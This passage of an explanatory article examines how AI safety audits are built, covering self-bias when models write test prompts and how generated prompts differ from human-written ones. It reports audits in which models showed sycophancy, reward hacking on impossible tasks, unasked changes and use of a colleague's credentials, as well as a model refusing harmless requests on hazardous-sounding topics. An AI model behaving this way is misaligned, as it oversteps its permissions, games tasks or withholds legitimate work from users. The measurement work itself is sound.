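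Familiar wording would probably also lower the violation rate if a model understands a request better when it is worded the way the model would word it. Familiar wording could instead raise the rate if it makes a harmful request seem more ordinary. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is more common.

A generator may also decline to write the most dangerous prompts. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ran audits that tried to get other models to follow harmful instructions. Safeguards blocked its calls as a possible cybersecurity risk, and the researchers had to exclude those audits from the analysis. Missing prompts like these lower most models' violation rates, but the generator's own model may be an exception, because it may also refuse to answer the requests it refuses to write. The test then omits requests that it would have handled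 well.

Selecting prompts on which one model failed puts that model at a disadvantage, as with model C in the earlier example. In SpecEval, this may have offset any advantage GPT-4.1 had on its own prompts, so its published rate doesn't show the size or direction of any self-bias.

### Pairing every generator with every model

An auditor can measure self-bias with a crossed design, in which every generator is paired with every audited model, including itself. Suppose models E, F and G each write a set of prompts and each answer all three sets, and one unrelated judge assesses the answers. These are invented violation rates:

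| | E answers | F answers | G answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's prompts | **5%** | 11% | 14% |
| F's prompts | 11% | **11%** | 17% |
| G's prompts | 14% | 17% | **17%** |

Differences between the models and between their prompts explain most of the table. F breaks the rules three points more often than E, and G three points more often than F. F's prompts also produce violation rates three points higher than E's, and G's produce rates three points higher than F's. These differences alone would put the bold cells at 8%, 14% and 20%. Each cell is actually three points lower, and that gap is the self-bias. Statisticians call it an interaction because it depends on the pairing of generator and audited model, not on either one alone.

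Simply comparing each model's rate on its own prompts with its average on the others would give −7.5 points for E, −3 for F and +1.5 for G, because the sets differ in difficulty. The following calculation removes that difference, where R_EF is F's violation rate on E's prompts:

S = ½ (R_EE + R_FF − R_EF − R_FE)

For E and F, this is ½ (5 + 11 − 11 − 11), or −3 points. With only two models, S is the average of their self-biases. An auditor who tests three or more can estimate each model's self-bias separately, assuming there is no interaction between any model and the prompts written by a different model.

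The judge should stay the same throughout. If it is biased towards E, it lowers E's rate on every set, and the calculation cancels this out. If each generator also judges the answers to its own prompts, the result mixes two kinds of self-bias, as in the combined test by Xu and colleagues.

A crossed audit needs many prompts. With violation rates near 10% and 1,000 independent prompts from each generator, the 95% margin of error on S is about 1.9 points. With 50 prompts from each, it is about 8 points, so a self-bias of three points would be easy to miss. Near-duplicate prompts would widen both margins.

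Auditors who only want a fair comparison might leave out each model's results on its own prompts, which can work for rankings but can distort the gaps between models. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models help people manage their emotions, used two models as simulated users, and each gave its own model a higher score. With those scores removed, the rankings from the two simulated users had a correlation of 0.93. In the table above, however, leaving out the bold cells gives averages of 12.5%, 14% and 15.5%. This halves the real gaps between the models, because E's average then excludes the easiest prompts and G's excludes the hardest. Averaging all three sets gives 10%, 13% and 16%, which keeps the gaps and reduces the self-bias in each average to one point. A fourth model that wrote no prompts wouldn't get that one-point advantage, so it would look slightly worse than it should.

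Interactions can also have causes other than self-bias. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an experiment with about 60,000 safety results, found that models' rankings depended on the benchmark. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), GPT models broke more rules on rewritten requests than on real ones, while Claude models broke fewer, apparently because the two sets covered different topics. A lower violation rate on a model's own prompts is therefore stronger evidence of self-bias if it recurs across several models and prompt sets.

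### Crossed results from safety tests

No published study appears to have measured self-bias in violation rates by having several models both write the prompts and answer them, but two smaller experiments come close.

In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested whether models keep following a safety rule when circumstances make it harmful. A generator updated each of 51 multiple-choice dilemmas with news that changed which action was best. For instance, waiting becomes the harmful choice if a process is encrypting a file server. The failure rate is the share of dilemmas in which a model first answered correctly but kept the same answer after the update.

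| Audited model | Failures with Gemini 3 Flash's updates | Failures with GPT-5.4-mini's updates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.8% | 24.4% |

For the Gemini and GPT families, S is −4.4 points, which would mean models do slightly better on updates from their own family. But the margin of error is about 12 points, assuming the four rates are independent. The result also depends entirely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose increase of 11.1 points amounts to five dilemmas. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on its own family's updates. Choi and Kwon say the pattern is consistent with mild bias within a family, though none of the differences is significant. They emphasise that Claude had the highest failure rate with both generators. But Gemini went from the lowest rate to the second highest, so the choice of generator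 could matter a good deal when models have similar failure rates.

Slater and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 use Petri to audit Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on coding tasks. Each pairing of auditor and target had 20 conversations per behaviour. Three models from other developers scored the conversations from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. Sycophancy here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, and reward hacking meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible task.

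| Generator | Sycophancy: Grok | Sycophancy: DeepSeek | Reward hacking: Grok | Reward hacking: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.35 | 5.70 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.35 | 7.40 | 4.78 | 3.85 |

The study was designed to test whether extra material helps the generator, but its averages also allow a rough estimate of self-bias. On sycophancy, Grok scored 2.35 points better than DeepSeek when GPT-5.6 ran the audit and 5.05 points better when Grok did. The interaction, which is the first gap minus the second, is −2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. It was also negative when the generator had a real codebase (−4.6) or records of the audited model's past behaviour (−2.8). On reward hacking, the interaction was +0.9, well within the margin of error, and its sign changed with the material provided.

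The sycophancy result is the best sign so far that self-bias might affect a safety audit, but it is weak evidence because Grok was the only model that both wrote prompts and was audited. Grok may simply be good at writing prompts that make DeepSeek sycophantic. Auditing GPT-5.6 as well would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers left it out because they expected high costs and many refusals.

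Other studies show that the choice of generator affects scores, but not whether a model scores better on its own prompts. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied the audited model, the generator and the judge on eight Norwegian safety scenarios. The audited model accounted for the most variation in scores, but the generator's share was also substantial. The researchers warn that changing the generator alters the differences between audited models as well as their absolute scores. That implies an interaction between generator and audited model, but their statistical model includes only separate effects for the three roles. Apart from GPT-5, all their models were versions of Qwen3.5, so there were also few pairs of unrelated models to compare.

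*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios and measures how often a behaviour occurs in them. Political questions written by GPT-5 were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more often than any other model's. The model that ran the conversations could also change the result. One test compared a normal model with one instructed to become steadily more enthusiastic. The gap between them was only about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six when the other models tested did. In Bloom's main comparison of 16 models, several of them Claude models, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and judged them. Because no other model wrote prompts for this comparison, any advantage or handicap the Claude models had on Claude's prompts would look like a real difference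 in behaviour.

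## Do generated and human-written prompts give the same violation rates?

Generated and human-written prompts often give different violation rates, and either kind can give the higher rate. The most detailed comparison is in *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper that tested four models on medical advice and self-harm. It compared human-written prompts with prompts that a model generated from a simple instruction and prompts generated from a taxonomy, a tree of topics and subtopics. The prompts from the simple instruction mostly gave lower violation rates than the human-written ones, and the prompts from the taxonomy gave higher rates.

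### How NodeSyn turns a taxonomy into prompts

An auditor starts with a concept, such as self-harm, and its definition. A language model proposes broad categories (Level 1) and topics within each category (Level 2), and experts correct them. Reviewers agreed on these two levels at least 90% of the time. The reviewers disagreed much more about the specific terms at Level 3, so the researchers fine-tuned a model to produce these terms, using 2,576 expert-written examples on subjects from harassment to education. In a blind review, taxonomies from the tuned model were 88% accurate, compared with 60% for those from the untuned model.

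Another model searches the web for research on each topic and notes the occupations, social groups and countries affected. A template then combines the topic, the group and a use, such as seeking advice, into an instruction for a model to write prompts in that group's language. For example, the terms "Heritage", "Culinary" and "Recipes", combined with Poland, led to a prompt about a family making poppy seed roll for Christmas.

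The web evidence may have influenced the safety tests less than this description suggests. The search instruction for those tests is only to find three groups of people likely to ask about each category. It lists doctors, psychologists, patients and researchers as examples, and doesn't require a source.

### Four sets of prompts, four models

The table gives the violation rates. Google doesn't name the models, and its Models A and B are unrelated to the invented models A and B used earlier.

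| Rule | Model | Human-written | Generic | Taxonomy to Level 2 | Taxonomy to Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 20.28% | 9.00% | 23.56% | 26.74% |
| | B | 31.80% | 5.10% | 26.15% | 32.29% |
| | C | 17.51% | 6.90% | 26.72% | 31.25% |
| | D | 24.88% | 5.10% | 22.99% | 28.82% |
| Self-harm | A | 15.92% | 14.00% | 22.60% | 25.49% |
| | B | 8.93% | 2.00% | 15.38% | 15.88% |
| | C | 1.93% | 2.25% | 7.45% | 9.89% |
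| | D | 4.76% | 2.00% | 9.62% | 14.62% |

Generic prompts gave lower violation rates than human-written ones in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Model C on self-harm, where the rates differed by only 0.3 points. Prompts generated from the full taxonomy gave higher rates than the human-written ones in all eight, though the gap for Model B on medical advice was 0.5 points. When the taxonomy was cut off at Level 2, the generated prompts gave higher rates in six of the eight.

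The choice of prompts also changes how the models rank on medical requests. Model B has the highest violation rate on the human-written medical prompts but shares the lowest rate on the generic ones. Its rate is 11.5 points higher than Model A's on the human-written prompts and 3.9 points lower on the generic ones. Model C has the lowest rate on the human-written medical prompts but the second highest on the Level 3 prompts. On self-harm, however, the human-written and Level 3 prompts rank all four models in the same order.

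Even there, no single factor converts one rate into the other. The Level 3 rate on self-harm is 1.6 times the human-written rate for Model A and 5.1 times for Model C. The Model C figure is the source of the paper's headline claim that NodeSyn's failure rates are up to five times those of human-written benchmarks.

The study's cleanest comparison is between the two taxonomy sets, because they come from the same pipeline and differ mainly in the Level 3 terms. Adding those terms raised the average violation rate from 24.86% to 29.78% on medical advice and from 13.76% to 16.47% on self-harm. The p-values, the chances of an increase at least this large if the added terms made no difference, were 0.0027 and 0.0076 respectively.

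Those p-values are probably too small. Sets of 348 Level 2 and 288 Level 3 medical prompts reproduce the published rates and the first p-value, but only if every model's answer counts as a separate observation. Four models' answers to the same prompt aren't independent. If the correlation between their verdicts were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the p-values would rise to about 0.04 and 0.06. With 288 prompts, each model's medical rate also has a margin of error of about five points, which is more than the gap between the Level 3 and human-written rates for Models B and D.

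Rating errors add more uncertainty. A single language model judged all the answers, and when people reviewed 700 of its ratings, they found 60 errors, or 8.57%. That error rate is larger than the increase from the Level 3 terms. The increase would still be real if the judge made the same errors on both sets, but some of it could come from false alarms if the judge made more of them on the longer, more specific Level 3 prompts. The overall error rate doesn't show which happened.

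### What counted as a failure

On medical advice, a model failed only if it answered without a disclaimer. An answer that began "I'm an AI, not a doctor" and then recommended doses of a drug therefore passed, while a sound answer without the disclaimer failed.

This rule helps explain the low rates on the generic prompts, which were meant to be adversarial. The generator was instructed to demand a diagnosis or treatment, add urgency, and try to get around the model's safeguards, for example by asking it to answer as a friendly neighbour. But a blunt demand for a diagnosis is an obvious cue for a disclaimer. The taxonomy prompts that produced the most failures concerned malpractice liability and emergency medical protocols, where a model may not treat its answer as medical advice. Rashid and colleagues also found the generic prompts more explicit than the other sets. An instruction to be adversarial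 can therefore lower the violation rate if it makes the generator write requests that models easily recognise.

The self-harm rule may have had the opposite effect on the taxonomy prompts. The paper says that a response should offer help resources "when warranted", but the judge's instructions leave out that condition and define a safe response as one that includes such resources. Many taxonomy prompts are written from a professional's point of view. For Model B, the prompts that contributed most to the failure rate included some written as if by researchers, about the severity of injuries, and some written as if by healthcare professionals, about social isolation. A factual answer to a researcher could fail because it lacked a helpline number. Whether that is a violation depends on the rule, but it is a less serious failure than giving a suicidal person instructions for self-harm.

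The main judge found more failures on the human-written prompts than on the generic ones for three of the four models. The researchers also used three guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe content, to assess the self-harm answers. Two of these instead flagged answers to generic prompts more often than answers to human-written ones (4.16% against 2.08%, and 0.19% against 0.07%). All three flagged answers to the Level 3 prompts most often, although for one of them the lead over the generic prompts was only 0.05 points.

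The guard models flagged at most 4.21% of the answers to Level 3 prompts, while the main judge failed 16.47%. Rashid and colleagues see this gap as a deficiency in the guard models, but it could also come from a difference in rules. The policy they gave one guard model prohibits dangerous content, such as instructions for suicide, but doesn't require answers to include help resources.

### Where the human-written prompts came from

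Rashid and colleagues count a higher failure rate as a success, which is the right standard for a stress test. But we could conclude that generic prompts understate the violation rate in actual use only if the human-written prompts represented real requests, which seems unlikely given those prompts' sources.

The medical prompts came from two published collections, neither of which is a sample of what patients ask. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityMedQA, which is designed to draw out biased answers. Some of its questions contain a prejudiced premise that the model should challenge. *Aloe* (Gururajan, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2024) provided the other collection, which combines prompts from earlier attacks on AI models with some new ones, for a total of 1,675 adversarial prompts in 12 attack styles.

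Some of the "human-authored" medical prompts may have been written by a language model. A language model produced 3,758 (81%) of the 4,619 examples in EquityMedQA, and the NodeSyn paper doesn't specify which examples it used. If it included the model-written ones, the comparison is partly between two kinds of generated prompt.

For self-harm, the researchers cite a 2021 paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in online forums. Its data appear to be the Reddit posts described in Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection*, which come from forums about suicide, depression and teenage life. People wrote these posts for other forum members. A post may describe despair at length without asking for anything, and a model that receives one has a clear cue to offer support. One guard model classified about 86% of the human-written self-harm prompts as unsafe, but only 44% of the Level 3 prompts. People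 confide in AI assistants in similar ways, but they also ask indirect questions that would seldom appear on a forum about suicide.

The choice of baseline can also change the rate greatly. Pfohl and colleagues had health equity experts assess answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. The experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions, some of which were generated, and in 3.0% of answers to a set of non-adversarial health questions. An auditor might therefore conclude that generated prompts overstate the rate if the baseline is the second set, or understate it if the baseline is EquityMedQA.

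### A taxonomy lists topics but not their frequencies

A taxonomy can help keep generated prompt sets from missing topics. A model given only a short instruction may never produce a prompt about malpractice liability, but it has to write one if the topic is on a list it works through. Experts can also review the list for missing topics before anyone writes a prompt. The wider coverage helps auditors find failures, and the labels on each prompt show where those failures cluster.

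The taxonomy doesn't show how often users raise each topic, so by default its layout determines how many prompts each topic gets. NodeSyn's instructions specify three terms under every Level 2 topic and three user groups for every Level 1 category. Suppose a medical taxonomy has 50 topics, including malpractice liability, and the generator writes equally many prompts for each. If malpractice liability accounts for 0.1% of real medical requests, its 2% share of the prompts is 20 times too high. Dividing the topic into more precise terms wouldn't correct this.

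Some systems deliberately even out how often each category of prompt appears. *SafetyFlow* (2025), which uses a series of AI agents to build safety benchmarks, sorts existing prompts into a three-level taxonomy, and a generation agent then evens out the categories. If some of that imbalance reflected real use, removing it would make the set less representative.

The choice of seeds can also affect how often a model appears to refuse harmless requests. *Non-Functional Requirements to Hyperparameter Translation for Quantum Software via LLMs* (2026) tested models on 540 generated descriptions of software needs and 18 real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned no scorable answer for 13 of the generated descriptions, apparently because of its safety policies. All 13 came from five seeds on hazardous-sounding subjects, such as volcanic aerosols and antiviral molecules. These seeds produced ten descriptions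 each, so Claude failed in this way on 26% of their descriptions and on none of the rest.

The resulting rate of 2.4% is 26% multiplied by the share of hazardous-sounding seeds (9.3%). If the researchers had chosen ten such seeds out of 54, the same behaviour would have given about 4.8%. None of the 18 real descriptions concerned these subjects and none failed in this way, but 18 is too few to tell how common such subjects are. With no failures in 18, the 95% upper limit on the real rate is about 15%.

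### Comparisons outside NodeSyn

Pfohl and colleagues compared human-written and generated questions directly. Both sets were based on Med-PaLM 2's known failures. People wrote 150 questions and Med-PaLM 2 generated 3,558, of which raters assessed its answers to 661. Raters found bias in answers to the generated questions at a similar or lower rate than for the human-written ones, depending on the type of bias. They also saw fewer differences between Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor on the generated questions, which made those questions less useful for comparing models.

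Self-bias could have contributed to this result, since the model that wrote the questions also answered them. Results also depended on who rated the answers. In a separate test with pairs of questions that differed in a detail such as the patient's race, physicians found less bias on the generated pairs than on the human-written ones, but experts in health equity found similar rates of bias on both.

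Coding questions gave the opposite result. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist, which attackers can exploit by registering the invented names. Recommending such a package is an error rather than a rule violation, but the comparison is unusually large, with 20,163 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and 19,806 generated ones. The table gives the share of recommended packages that were invented, as a simple average of each source's two subsets.

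| Model | Stack Overflow questions | Generated questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.7% | 5.8% | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.5 |

Every model had a higher violation rate on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.4-mini having the lowest rates on the human-written questions and the highest, or joint highest, on the generated ones. But it declined or failed to give usable code for 31.5% of all prompts, and the rate excludes those cases. If it did so more often on the hard questions in one set than in the other, that could explain part of the reversal. The human-written questions come from Stack Overflow, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make them easier. Programmers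 wrote these questions because they wanted answers, but they were asking other programmers, not an AI assistant.

Generated and human-written tests can agree when they share a tight structure. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) expanded a gender-bias test called Winogender from 60 sentences to about 3,000. Each sentence mentions someone by occupation and leaves a pronoun blank, and the test compares the model's choice of pronoun with the real share of women in that occupation. For all but the smallest model, the generated sentences gave a result within the confidence interval of the original test. The agreement is encouraging, but an interval based on 60 sentences is wide. The researchers also spent 40 hours developing filters that kept the generated sentences to the original design.

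Perez and colleagues also released multiple-choice questions about risky tendencies, such as a desire for power, some written by people and some by a model. Crowdworkers judged the generated questions to be nearly as good as the human-written ones, and sometimes better. But *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* later found large differences in how models answered the two sets. The share of answers showing the tendency being tested differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of 16 categories.

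Faulty questions account for some of this. The re-test found reversed answer keys in two categories, and some generated questions hinted at which option to choose. Yet a model that graded the questions gave the generated set a higher average score, 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2. High scores for individual questions therefore don't show that two sets will give the same violation rate.

The researchers then regenerated the questions with a newer model and told it to write about topics they had extracted from the human-written questions. The gap fell to two or three points; using the newer model alone didn't reduce it that far. They left those topics out of their final sets because they wanted more variety and didn't regard the human-written questions as a gold standard.

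This suggests that the subject of a prompt may matter more than who wrote it. One can separate the two if both sets carry the same topic labels. Let h_k and g_k be the shares of human-written and generated prompts on topic k, and let H_k and G_k be the violation rates on those prompts. The difference between the overall rates is

R(generated) − R(human) = Σ (g_k − h_k) H_k + Σ g_k (G_k − H_k)

The first sum is the effect of differences in topic, and the second is the effect of everything that differs within a topic, such as wording, length and directness. If the second sum is small for each topic, an auditor who knows how often users raise each topic could reweight generated prompts with some confidence. If it is large, reweighting by topic would leave much of the error.

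NodeSyn labels its prompts by topic, but Rashid and colleagues report no matching breakdown for the human-written ones. Model B's medical rates of 31.8% and 5.1% could therefore differ because the two sets of prompts cover different subjects, ask about the same subjects in different ways, or both.

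## What changes when generation starts from real messages?

An auditor who doubts that a generator will choose the right subjects can have a model imitate, rewrite or continue real messages. This usually makes the prompts more realistic, but the frequency of each kind of prompt may be no closer to real use, because the auditor still decides which messages to start from and which results to keep.

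*EUDAIMONIA* shows the difference best because it gives separate violation rates for real messages and rewritten ones. Released in May 2026 and extended that autumn, it tested 26 models against a code of conduct that its researchers wrote with advice from psychologists and from trust-and-safety staff at AI companies. The code is about harmful intimacy, dependence and conversations that go on longer than the user needs. The benchmark covers nine of the code's rules, including rules against flattering users unprompted, inventing a life story, and failing to disclose that the model is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person.

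### How 1.4 million messages became 322

The real messages are the first messages of WildChat conversations. After removing duplicates and non-English ones, the researchers had 1,442,077. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, picked out 560,969 that looked like casual chat and checked ChatGPT's original replies against each rule. GPT-4o-mini rechecked the replies that Qwen flagged, and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked those that GPT-4o-mini also flagged, which left 1,047 candidates. Removing repeats and near-duplicates cut these to 368, and a manual review cut them to 322.

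Using the cheapest judge first made the search affordable, but it was also the weakest, and any violation it missed never reached the stronger ones. Every message was also selected because ChatGPT broke a rule when answering it. To make the set less specific to ChatGPT, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answer each message too, and added a check for every rule that any of them broke. The 322 messages ended up with 960 checks. The benchmark's violation rate is the share of checks that a model fails, which is lower than the share of messages on which it fails at least one. Grok 4.7, the best model overall, failed 13.8% of the checks but failed at least one check on 32.2% of the messages.

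These rates are far higher than the rate in ordinary traffic. The last judge confirmed violations for at most 1,047 of the 1.44 million messages, or about 0.07%. ChatGPT's true rate was probably higher, because the filters removed everything except casual chat and must have missed some violations. Still, GPT-4o fails 34.8% of the checks on the 322 messages that remain.

### Rewriting the near-misses

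The other 647 prompts began as near-misses, which were either casual messages that had drawn no violation or messages that had drawn one but were not casual chat. A randomly chosen model (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6) rewrote each near-miss to make an assistant more likely to break a particular rule. The model was instructed to keep the topic and tone, and was given three real messages that had triggered the violation and three that had not.

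A rewrite then had to pass three tests. First, one of the three older models answered it, and Claude Opus 4.6 had to find that the answer broke the rule. Second, Claude ranked the rewrite alongside three real messages by how likely a person was to have written each, and rejected the rewrite if it came last. Third, the embeddings of the rewrite and its source had to have a similarity of at least 0.75.

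The first test removed 23,796 rewrites, and the ranking removed another 3,357. These counts and the published pass rates imply that only 17% to 19% of all rewrites produced the intended violation. On the finished benchmark, the same three older models fail 53.8% of the checks. The benchmark also checks rules that the rewriter wasn't targeting, so the two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the gap probably comes from keeping the rewrites that worked.

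The ranking test was hard to pass because Claude could usually tell rewrites from real messages. If it couldn't, 75% of rewrites would have passed. Instead, 40.8% of GPT-5.4's rewrites passed, 36.0% of Gemini's and 28.9% of Claude's own. Claude showed no sign of favouring its own work.

People did much worse. Seven annotators were shown pairs of messages and asked which one was real. They were right 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the ranking test, and 36% of the time when it had failed. The researchers conclude that the rewrites are indistinguishable from real messages. The results do show that the rewrites can pass for real, but people who couldn't tell the difference should be right about half the time. These annotators apparently noticed some difference and misread it, perhaps because real messages are odder than people expect. Each survey had only ten questions, so a few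 unusual pairs may also have had a large effect.

Filtering only for realism can make a test drift from the rule it is meant to test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had models criticise audit messages for realism, GPT-5.5 took the audit's purpose into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5's audits strayed furthest from their instructions. In EUDAIMONIA, the violation test prevents this drift, but it also makes selection depend on the outcome.

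### Violation rates on the two halves

The table gives the rates for the 11 models with the lowest overall rates.

| Model | Real messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.8% | 28.1% |
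| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.9% | 30.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 44.0% |

Across all 26 models, the two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.92, but a high correlation is easy to get when the models' overall rates range from 13.8% to 67.3%. Among the seven models in the table with rates between 31% and 43% on real messages, the correlation is only 0.08. Either half can separate a very good model from a very bad one, but the two halves give almost unrelated rankings for models of similar quality.

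Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, does 4.7 points worse than GPT-5.4 on real messages and 7.5 points better on rewritten ones. If all checks are treated as independent, the margin of error on that 12.2-point swing is about five points. Five models moved by more than six points between the halves, while chance alone would seldom move a model by more than about 3.6. Each message has about three checks, so the checks aren't fully independent and the true margins are somewhat wider, but chance is still unlikely to explain the largest shifts.

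### Topics and rules

The two halves cover different subjects, which no check on single prompts would have caught. Small talk makes up 47.8% of the real messages but only about 8% of the rewritten ones. Personal development, such as habits and motivation, makes up 45.7% of the rewritten messages but only about 8% of the real ones. Both 8% figures are calculated from the totals for the whole benchmark. Matching the topics of either half to the other would mean replacing at least 40% of its prompts. The rewriters had to stay close to their sources, so this difference probably came less from their writing than from the choice of near-misses and from which rewrites survived the tests.

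Models also tend to break different rules in the two halves. They broke six of the nine rules more often on rewritten messages, especially the rule about disclosing that the assistant is an AI. GPT models break that rule in 67% of checks on average, compared with 36% for Claude models, and the researchers use this difference to explain why GPT models do worse on the rewrites.

This can only be part of the explanation. Checks of the disclosure rule make up 6.6% of the benchmark. Even if all of them were in the rewritten half, they would be 9.5% of its checks, and a 31-point difference on those would account for only about three of the 12.2 points. The three rules that real messages tested harder may matter more. These forbid flattery, artificially casual speech, and "engagement hooks", which are attempts to prolong a conversation or bring the user back. In a separate test on longer real conversations,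 Claude Opus 4.6 failed 86% of the checks on casual speech and 74% of those on flattery, compared with 18% and 45% for GPT-4o. If Claude has the same weaknesses in its first replies, the real half would expose them more than the rewritten half does.

The failure rate also depended on which model did the rewriting. Models failed 40.4% of the checks on GPT-5.4's rewrites, 44.7% on Claude's and 49.4% on Gemini's, although all three rewriters had the same instructions.

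Light rewording seems to change the average violation rate much less. The researchers paraphrased 18 real messages three times each, without trying to provoke violations, and compared six models' answers before and after. The verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons (21.9%), but 35 changes added a violation and 36 removed one. Some verdicts would probably have changed even with identical wording, because the models' answers are partly random. Eighteen messages are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that paraphrasing makes single verdicts unreliable without pushing the violation rate in either direction. It doesn't apply to rewriting messages to provoke violations and keeping only the successes.

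The real half isn't a correct baseline for judging the rewritten half, because both contain only prompts that made some model break a rule. The longer conversations show how much the choice of real material matters, even without rewriting. The researchers found 229 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules but a later one broke one, and had 16 models write the replies. Claude Opus 4.6, sixth best on the opening messages, came 14th, while GPT-4o came fourth. Each check in this test covers several replies, so the rates aren't comparable with those above. The earlier replies in each conversation are also ChatGPT's, which may suit some models better than others.

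Another problem is that developers can train on published messages, so the researchers keep the longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the opening messages were public, had the two lowest violation rates on both sets, so their good results don't seem to come from training on the published messages.

### Examples, summaries and continuations

The simplest way to use real messages is to put a few in the generator's instructions as examples. Airbnb's *CASTLE*, which is unrelated to the student-safety benchmark of the same name mentioned earlier, shows how little this can achieve. Before launching a search box that accepts ordinary sentences, Airbnb surveyed people about what they would type and collected 500 queries. After the launch, it could compare both the survey queries and several kinds of generated queries with what guests actually typed.

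| Queries | 1–2 words | 3–8 words | 9 or more words | Divergence from real lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 34.9% | 55.1% | 10.0% | – |
| Survey answers | 15.6% | 56.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 |
| Generated without examples | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 9.51 |
| Generated with survey answers as examples | 0% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 9.33 |
| *CASTLE*, from survey answers | 3.9% | 85.3% | 10.8% | 1.01 |
| *CASTLE*, from real queries | 8.1% | 86.7% | 5.2% | 0.75 |

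The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of query lengths. Adding examples barely changed it. It was much lower for Airbnb's own system, which also gives the generator details of two homes, one of which a guest preferred, and often instructs it to keep the structure of a particular example. Even with real queries as seeds, that system produced less than a quarter as many very short queries as guests type, and its advantage over the version seeded with survey answers could be due to chance. The survey answers themselves were closer in length to real queries than anything generated from them.

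The engineers blame the detailed instructions. Where a guest types "cabin", the generator writes "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort". An audit could lose its bluntest messages in the same way if its generator also receives a persona, a rule and a scenario. The generated queries were closer to real ones in subject matter. Their mix of features, such as location or amenities, matched real use about as well as the mix in the survey answers did. Airbnb generates about 10,000 queries a day from some 500 seeds. An audit built this way would have clusters of about 20 related prompts, so its effective sample would be smaller than its total number of prompts.

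A generator can instead work from a summary of each real conversation's main task, as the simulators tested by Liu and colleagues did. With one summary per conversation, the tasks keep their real frequencies if the original sample was representative. The generator still supplies the wording, the length and anything the summary leaves out, so the differences in style described earlier remain.

Continuing a real conversation keeps all of its text up to the point where the generator takes over. Lim and Neo did this with 100 public coding sessions and three scenarios. In one, the user only asks questions, and the test is whether the model changes anything without being asked. In another, a file that the model needs to edit is read-only. In the third, the model's password or key fails, but a colleague's is in a nearby file.

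The realism of a test depended mostly on the real session it started from. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the realism win rate, and differences between scenarios for 0.1%. Violation rates ranged from 1% to 94% and depended mainly on the scenario. Models used the colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of sessions. Each of the three models audited had the highest rate in a different scenario, so their ranking on an overall score would depend on how many tests of each scenario the auditor ran. The auditor can't use the real sessions to choose those numbers, because the sessions don't show how often a developer's credentials fail next to a file containing someone else's.

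The choice of sessions also changed the frequencies. Lim and Neo balanced the sample across projects, because about 30 of 100 randomly chosen sessions would have come from a single codebase, and they left out sessions that already contained misconduct. Both choices were sensible ways to get varied, clean starting points, but they made the sample differ from the mix of sessions in real use.

An auditor can also use a real software environment and invent only the request. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran coding audits inside software that developers use, such as Claude Code, so that the standing instructions and tool descriptions matched those in real use. The realism win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Kissane and colleagues supplied real codebases and found that the generator was more likely to make up its own instead of using them when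 they were less relevant to the scenario.

### Tests built from incidents

Tests can also start from real failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into adversarial tests, and improved the model and its safeguards before restoring limited access.

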